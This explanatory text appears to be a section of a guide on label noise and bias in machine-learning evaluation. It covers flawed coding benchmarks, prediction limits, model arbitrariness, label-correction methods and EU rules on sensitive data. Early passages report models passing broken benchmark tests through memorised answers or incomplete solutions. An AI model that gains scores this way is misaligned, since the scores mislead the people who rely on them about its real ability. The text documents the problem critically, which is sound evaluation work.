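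In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025), Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems had solved. They judged 14 of the 40 invalid and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. OpenAI then audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, had serious flaws, which would mean that at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed.

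Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required details missing from the description, such as a particular name for a new function. Others had tests for features that the description did not include. The two audits covered different tasks, and reviewers also have to judge how much a good engineer could be expected to guess. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, the research group that published the 2025 estimate, now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" but still gives the figure of 5% to 10%.

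If no model could solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models' 80.9% would mean they had solved nearly all the valid tasks. But models can pass a faulty test if the answer was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included information about the setting from the software's later release notes. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. This is the same problem as in the table of 1,000 cases, because learning a test's peculiarities raises a model's score without making it better at programming.

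OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two further reviews, in which AI agents supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

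A model can score 80% on such a benchmark because some broken tasks are too easy to pass. Their tests check only part of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions get full marks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined a related problem. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed solutions that had passed the automatic tests, and they would have rejected many of them. A benchmark can therefore contain both errors that lower scores and errors that raise them, and nobody can tell from the total which kind has the larger effect.

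Tests written by experts also contain errors. Mathematicians wrote and checked the unpublished problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Few people can check the answers to such problems, but AI models that can nearly solve them can now help.

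### Outcomes that can't be predicted

A score can also be low when every label is right. For the applicants in an earlier example who had the same grades and interview score, the best rule was right only 70% of the time. If 5% of the test labels are also wrong at random, the score falls to 68%. Rechecking the labels could recover those 2 points, but only new information about the applicants could reduce the other 30 points of error. Some of the events that decide how well the applicants do may not have happened yet when the model makes its prediction.

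The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested how well models can predict what happens in people's lives. The organisers gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 features collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The organisers compared the predictions with outcomes the teams had not seen.

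The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. A model that predicts the average for everyone gets about 0, and a perfect model gets 1. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A simple regression with four features did almost as well.

Ian Lundberg and colleagues followed this up in 2024 with interviews with 40 families from the same study. They divide prediction error into irreducible error, which corresponds to the noise term in the earlier split of a model's error, and learning error, which corresponds to bias and variance. The competition's results alone don't show how large each kind is, since another method might have found a pattern that all 160 teams missed. But the interviews give reasons to expect a lot of irreducible error in predictions about people's lives.

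### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models with the same score may make mistakes about different people. If each is right about 90% of applicants, they can disagree about as many as 20%. For those applicants, the decision depends on which model the firm happens to use.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis by A. Feder Cooper, uses "self-consistency" to measure how often two models trained on different random samples of the same data agree about a person. If 90 of 100 models accept an applicant, 82% of pairs agree. If 50 accept and 50 reject, fewer than half of the pairs agree, and the decision is effectively a coin toss. The thesis proposes combining the models and giving no prediction where they disagree too much.

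Such variation can look like discrimination. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment on common fairness datasets, in which most models were close to fair once arbitrary predictions were accounted for, before any fairness method was applied. A difference in error rates between two groups may therefore come partly from the instability of one trained model. People may still be treated unfairly, because somebody has to decide about those for whom the combined model gives no answer, and these people may come disproportionately from one group. The experiment also measured errors against recorded labels, which can hide unfairness if the labels are poor proxies.

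Cooper and colleagues argue that arbitrary predictions are so common in social prediction that good accuracy and fairness figures may have little value in practice. This argument is strongest for decisions about individuals. An agency that only wants to know how many people will need a service can accept models that identify different people.

Scores on language-model benchmarks vary similarly between training runs and within one run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied 30 benchmarks and 375 models and found that averaging results from several checkpoints of a run made comparisons more reliable.

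### What a claim should state

Suppose the hiring firm from the earlier examples announces that its model "identifies able applicants with 90% accuracy". A claim that the evidence could support would be longer:

> The model correctly predicted the managers' hiring decisions on 90% of 1,000 applications to this firm from the past two years (margin of error: 2 points). When other managers reviewed 200 of the applications, they disagreed with 15% of the recorded decisions. Ten models trained on different samples scored between 88% and 91%, and two of them typically gave different predictions for 12% of applicants.

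This version identifies what the model predicts as a manager's decision rather than ability, and it includes an estimate of the error in the labels. The second review shows that the difference between scores of 90% and 92% may be meaningless, though it doesn't show which manager was right and can't reveal a prejudice the managers share. An applicant can see from the ten models' results how much depends on chance.

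The claim also covers only applicants to one firm in one period. Malik warns that even within such a population, the usual test on held-out data can overstate a model's performance if the cases are related. If a hospital's records include several visits by the same patient, some visits may end up in the training data and others in the test data, and the model can score well by recognising the patient. Keeping all of a patient's visits on one side of the split prevents this. For strong evidence that a model will work elsewhere, Malik recommends an experiment or a test on genuinely new data.

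*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published ranking on a coding benchmark include audit results, a list of requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't mention, and checks for leaked answers. Developers should also report a score on a cleaner subset of the tasks where one exists. If two models swap ranks between the full set and the subset, a buyer has reason to doubt that either one is better.

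## What practitioners can do about noisy and biased records

Each remedy suits a particular fault, so a developer has to find out what is wrong with a record before choosing a method. The checks that take the least effort come before any training.

### Before training

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, advise institutions to define the problem before anyone looks at data. The people who will use the system and those it will affect should first discuss its goals, what would count as success and what could go wrong. A team that starts from an available table tends to train models on whatever outcomes it contains and to go ahead once one is accurate enough. For the hiring firm, the discussion might produce a definition of ability such as "can do this job without help after three months". The firm can then ask how closely "hired"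 matches that definition, and whether it could record something closer.

Better labels may be worth paying for, though developers often treat existing administrative records as fixed. A health service could pay for blood tests for a sample of people and train a diabetes model on the results instead of on doctors' diagnoses, which leave out undiagnosed cases. As Liu and colleagues point out, it would have to weigh the benefit against the drawbacks, which can include monitoring people's lives more closely.

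The next step is to document how the data was produced. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for this in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), modelled on the data sheets for electronic components. It covers why the dataset was created, what each entry represents, how the entries were collected, cleaned and labelled, and which uses are unsuitable. For the hiring record, a datasheet would list which managers decided, what they saw of each application and whether the criteria changed over the years. It would also state that job performance data exists only for people the firm hired. A datasheet does not correct the data, and it contains only what its writers know and are willing to admit, but it is often the best source for the assumptions needed to correct biased labels.

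To measure random error, a developer can have several people label the same sample independently. If two labellers each have an error rate of e and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of yes-or-no cases. If they disagree on 18% of cases, then each is wrong 10% of the time. Using the majority label from three such labellers reduces the error rate to 2.8%.

This calculation fails when labellers share errors. Suppose each of three managers rejects 60% of the able applicants from group B, independently of the others. The majority then rejects 65% of them, so voting makes the bias slightly worse. If all three reject the same people, they never disagree, and the estimated error rate is zero. A developer can look for a shared prejudice by giving some labellers copies of the applications with the names changed, as in the correspondence experiments. If the ratings change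 with the name, the labellers treat the groups differently, even if they agree with each other.

### Finding individual wrong labels

Where mistakes are scattered, software can pick out suspicious labels for people to check. Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used in their audit of ten test sets, compares each label with a model's prediction. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* sets out the steps:

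1. Split the data into, say, five parts, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the cases that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag a case if the predicted probability of a different class reaches that class's threshold.

If the model gives people labelled "hired" an average predicted chance of 0.7 of being hired, the method uses 0.7 as the threshold for that class. It flags a rejected applicant with a predicted chance of 0.75, but not one with 0.6. Setting a separate threshold for each class allows for a model that is generally more confident about one class than another. The method still flags some unusual cases as wrong labels, so people have to review the flags. In the audit of test sets, crowd workers confirmed only about half of the flagged errors.

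Another approach uses influence functions, which estimate how each training case affects a model's errors on other cases. Brunet and colleagues used the same idea to trace bias in word vectors to newspaper articles. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, applied it to wrong labels. Let gₖ be the slope of the loss on test case k as the model's parameters change, gⱼ the same slope for training case j, and H the curvature of the average training loss. Then

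influence of j on k = −gₖ · H⁻¹gⱼ.

A positive influence means that giving training case j more weight would increase the error on test case k. For example, in a model with one parameter, the error on the test case might rise as the parameter increases (slope 3), while the error on the training case falls (slope −2). If the curvature is 4, the influence is −3 × (−2)/4 = 1.5, so the training case is harmful. Training cases with a high average influence over all misclassified test cases are suspect.

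In one experiment with images of handwritten fours and nines, Jørgensen and colleagues relabelled a random 20% of the training nines as fours. At one cut-off, the scores flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones. About 1,190 of the 11,791 labels were wrong, so roughly 96% of the flagged labels were errors.

The results were much weaker for chest X-rays, where the researchers relabelled 20% of the images showing fluid around the lungs as negative. Wrong labels still tended to have higher scores, but many correct ones had high scores too. For one misclassified image, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. If half of the training images were originally positive, one in ten had a wrong label, and ten images chosen at random would include three or more wrong labels about 7% of the time. The network had 11 million parameters, so the researchers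 calculated the curvature only for its last layer, which may be one reason the results were weaker.

Influence functions also depend on the test labels, which were correct in the handwriting experiment. A firm that takes its test labels from the same managers would mark a model wrong for recognising an able B applicant whom they had rejected. The influence scores would then flag the correctly labelled training cases that had led the model to the right answer.

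### Biases that a model learns

Methods that look for labels that break a pattern can miss a consistent bias. If the managers rejected nearly every able applicant from group B, a model that can identify the group predicts rejection for all of them. Its predictions then match the biased labels, so confident learning does not flag the rejections.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* measures this effect for models that mark which pixels of an image belong to an object. The researchers took 30,000 outlined photographs of faces and shrank the outlines in a growing share of the women's pictures. Confident learning flagged 3.1% of the pixels in the women's pictures as suspicious before any change, 9.3% when a quarter of the outlines were too small, and 15.0% when half were. For men the share stayed near 3%. When all of the women's outlines were too small, the signal weakened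 because the model had learned to draw them that way. The estimated net share of missing pixels was then 2.9%, down from 6.1% when half of the outlines were too small.

Measuring accuracy against the altered outlines was also misleading. The usual measure of accuracy is the area that the predicted and recorded outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. The gap in accuracy between men and women seemed to shrink from 11.4 to 10.0 points as the share of altered outlines rose from a half to three quarters, but it grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the original outlines.

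The researchers treat the bias as a style of drawing. During training, the network learns a separate set of adjustments for each group. When it makes predictions, it applies one reference group's adjustments to everyone. With half of the women's outlines altered, this cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5. None of nine other methods, including fairness requirements and corrections for random noise, reduced it. With every outline altered, the new method cut the gap from 21.0 points to 8.9. The other methods helped more on pictures of skin lesions, where most narrowed the gap from 19.6 points to between 13 and 15, but the new method narrowed it to between 6 and 7.

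This remedy requires a reference group with reliable labels. An automatic version picks the group whose labels the network fits more easily early in training, but images can be easy to fit even when they are poorly labelled. If every group's labels are biased, the model reproduces the bias of the reference group.

### Letting an algorithm change the labels

A developer can let an algorithm correct suspicious labels instead of having people review them. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, compared six such algorithms on nine public datasets. They split each dataset into two groups by one attribute and changed some of one group's labels to positive. In a second version, they also changed some of the other group's labels to negative. They trained logistic regressions on the corrected labels and tested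 them on the original, unaltered ones.

The algorithm that came closest to restoring the original labels trains many models on the record and relabels the cases where their votes go most strongly against the recorded label. But a model trained on its output hardly differed from one trained on the biased labels. An algorithm can match most of the original labels by changing little. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, all to the disadvantage of one group. The unchanged record matches 90% of the original labels. An algorithm that corrects all 100 but introduces 150 new errors, spread evenly across both groups, matches only 85%, although its errors no longer favour either group.

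Another algorithm sorts the cases into clusters several times and gives each case the most common label among similar cases. It reduced the difference between the groups the most but made the models considerably less accurate. A hybrid algorithm offered the best compromise. It treats labels as reliable if they match the majority in their cluster, trains two very different models on the cases with reliable labels, and relabels a doubtful case only if both models predict the same label for it.

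Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tried correcting the test labels, since a real developer would not have the original labels. Three of the six algorithms then made the models look more accurate than they were. The group attributes in these datasets were chosen arbitrarily, so the algorithms may rank differently on records of actual discrimination, where group membership often affects many features at once.

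### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows how often a group's labels are wrong doesn't have to find out which ones. With a and b again the shares of true positives and true negatives that the record mislabels, Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with

for a recorded positive: [(1 − b)L₊ − aL₋] / (1 − a − b)

for a recorded negative: [(1 − a)L₋ − bL₊] / (1 − a − b).

Here L₊ is the loss the prediction would have if the true label were positive, and L₋ is the loss if it were negative. On average over the random errors, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the true labels.

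The group B applicants in the earlier example have a true chance of 0.6, which appears in the record as 0.42 (a = 0.3 and b = 0). Of 100 such applicants, the record lists 42 as able and 58 as not able, so a model trained in the ordinary way rejects them all. With the corrected loss, accepting them all adds −0.3/0.7 for each recorded positive and 1 for each recorded negative, for a total of −18 + 58 = 40. Rejecting them all adds 1/0.7 for each recorded positive and 0 for each recorded negative, for a total of 60. These totals are the true numbers of mistakes, and the model now accepts the applicants because accepting has the lower total.

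Wang and colleagues use separate error rates for each group and correct both the loss and the fairness requirement. One of their examples has 100 people in group A and 400 in group B. Half of each group is truly positive, and the features show which people are. Group A's labels are correct, but the record lists 140 of the 200 negatives in group B as positive.

A rule fitted to group A alone makes no mistakes. Suppose the firm instead wants a single rule for both groups that satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels. The true rule fails this requirement because it accepts all of A's recorded positives but only 200 of the 340 in B. Wang and colleagues choose a rule that accepts half of the recorded positives in each group. Accepting everyone also meets the requirement and makes fewer recorded mistakes. Both rules are wrong about half of group A, whose labels were correct.

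The fairness requirement is only one cause of this damage. Even without it, a single rule for both groups would accept all 250 true negatives, because the record lists 140 of them, more than half, as positive. But the requirement, unless corrected, also rules out the true rule. With b = 0.7 for group B and no errors for group A, the true rule makes zero mistakes under the corrected loss, and a corrected requirement allows it.

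The error rates are hard to estimate. Trusted experts can relabel a sample, but a small sample gives only rough estimates. If 30 of 100 able B applicants in the sample were wrongly rejected, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. A recorded rate of 0.42 could then correspond to a true rate between 0.53 and 0.69. Experts who share the managers' prejudice will underestimate the error rate. The correction also assumes that everyone in a group with the same true answer has the same chance of a wrong label. As a + b approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero, so chance variation in the sample affects the result more.

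### Writing the bias down as a program

*ProbLog4Fairness* deals with more complicated faults by having developers describe them in ProbLog, a programming language for rules that hold with a stated probability. In a loan example, one rule gives applicants from a poor neighbourhood a 10% chance of facing a negative bias, and another grants the loan to applicants who can repay it and do not face that bias. A neural network estimates the probability that an applicant can repay. If this is 0.8 for someone from a poor neighbourhood, the program calculates a 0.72 chance that the record shows a loan. Training compares the 0.72 with the recorded decision and adjusts the network. After training, the bank uses the network's predictions without the program.

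For biased labels, the program needs the same error rates as loss correction. Its advantage is that developers can add further rules for random mistakes or distorted features, and other people can read and dispute the rules. For example, a rule can adjust for how "days worked in the past three years" understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave. The program can also describe historical bias by estimating what people's features and outcomes would have been without past discrimination. These estimates are judgments, because nobody can collect data from a world without that discrimination.

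The probabilities have to come from background knowledge or from a small sample with both biased and correct values. Practitioners can't estimate them while training the network, because the record alone doesn't determine them. In simulations with the right probabilities, the models came close to those trained on correct labels, and slightly wrong probabilities did little harm.

A more realistic test used data on 856 students whose exam results were known. In an earlier study, researchers had primed annotators to be biased against male students and asked them to predict who would pass. ProbLog4Fairness, trained on these predictions, forecast the actual results better than the other corrections, though not as well as a model trained on the results themselves. The other corrections would have looked better if measured against the annotators' labels. A simpler program that ignored errors in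 the students' favour outperformed the full one. Only 149 students had failed, which may have been too few to estimate how often annotators wrongly expected a pass.

### Data on group membership

Corrections that differ by group, and most fairness checks, require knowing who belongs to which group, but that information can also be wrong. People may hide their religion or sexual orientation in a survey, and some developers guess race from photographs or social class from postcodes.

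Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, prove a limit on how unfair a model can be to the true groups when it is fair to the recorded ones. Suppose the recorded groups have the right sizes, but 10% of one group's members are recorded in another. A model that accepts all recorded groups at the same rate can still accept the true group at a rate up to 10 percentage points above or below the overall rate. To do better, a developer can collect both recorded and true membership for a small sample, then train the model to be fair under every assignment of people to groups that is consistent with the sample. In two case studies, this method met the fairness criteria for the true groups on average, while relying on the recorded groups did not.

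In the European Union, data on matters such as ethnic origin, religion and health belong to "special categories" that organisations generally may not process. (Sex and age are not among them.) The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, and an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 widened it. The official text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deletes Article 10(5) and inserts a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems, such as many of those for employment or education, may use these data where strictly necessary if they meet six conditions:

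- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms, protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
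- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a extends the exception, on the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. For them, the possible bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The extension allows these organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the extension on the grounds that bias can also result from how an organisation uses a system, or arise in systems outside the high-risk class, such as some tools that score applications for public permits.

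The European Commission had proposed to require only that the processing be necessary, but the Council and Parliament raised this to "strictly necessary" during the negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). EU data protection bodies had recommended the stricter wording in January 2026, the National Law Review reports. The digital rights network EDRi is still critical, and its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists the rules on these data among the safeguards that the amendment weakens or complicates.

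The conditions protect the people in the data, but they make some checks harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would keep the data from an outside auditor. An organisation that had deleted the data would need to collect them again to repeat the test. Repeating the test matters because bias can change after a correction, as it did in Amsterdam, where the welfare model's bias reversed after the city had corrected it.

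### Changing the decision instead of the model

A better prediction does not always lead to a better decision. Liu and colleagues describe a programme that required unemployed people at the highest predicted risk of using up their benefits to take part in job services. The people who gained most from the services had a moderate risk, so even a perfect prediction of risk would have selected the wrong people. An institution in this position needs to estimate how much the help changes each group's outcomes, preferably with an experiment.

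A simple rule may also work as well as a model. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used more than 40 features to score pupils in grades 6 to 9 on their risk of dropping out. Research that Liu and colleagues cite found that using information about schools and districts could be just as effective for targeting support as using the individual scores. The state could therefore have supported whole schools without scoring any child.

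Expanding a program can do more good than selecting participants more accurately. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people would benefit from a training course with 100 places. A lottery would reach 20 of them on average. A model that doubles the hit rate would reach 40, as would a lottery for 200 places. Liu and colleagues cite a study of unemployment prediction in Germany that found that expanding very scarce resources usually does more good than improving the predictions.

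They also suggest lotteries among eligible people as an alternative to prediction, and give examples from health care, housing and research funding. A lottery gives everyone in the pool the same chance, so errors in the records affect only who is eligible. It also lets the institution measure the effect of the help by comparing winners with losers. But it does not use any real information about who needs help most, which is a serious loss when needs differ greatly.

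An institution that decides against a model still has to make the decision some other way. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model with that alternative, such as fixed priority rules or staff discretion, which may be more biased. The comparison should include the cost of maintaining and checking a model, and whether people can contest its errors. In Idaho, an assessment system led to unexplained cuts of 20% to 30% in disabled people's benefits. Outside experts could reconstruct the system only after a long class action, and they found many of its decisions essentially arbitrary.

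The table matches each diagnosis with a method and its main assumption.

| Diagnosis | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered labelling mistakes | Repeated labelling, or human review of flagged labels | The mistakes don't follow a pattern that labellers share or the model can learn |
| One group's labels are wrong at a known rate | Loss correction | The rate is right and applies throughout the group |
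| Several known sources of bias | A program that describes them | The description and its probabilities are right |
| One group's labels are wrong at an unknown rate | Reweighting or a fairness requirement | The other group's labels are correct and the groups are alike |
| Labels reflect traits that should not count | A rubric of relevant features | Experts can list what matters |
| The label is a poor proxy | A different or newly collected label | The new label is closer to the construct |
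| Outcomes are missing for rejected people | Exploration | The institution can afford some unsuccessful choices |
| The record is accurate but reflects past injustice | A different construct or decision | The institution can justify the change and bear its cost |
| Predicted risk doesn't identify who would benefit | Experiments, more resources, simple rules or a lottery | The eligibility rules are sound |
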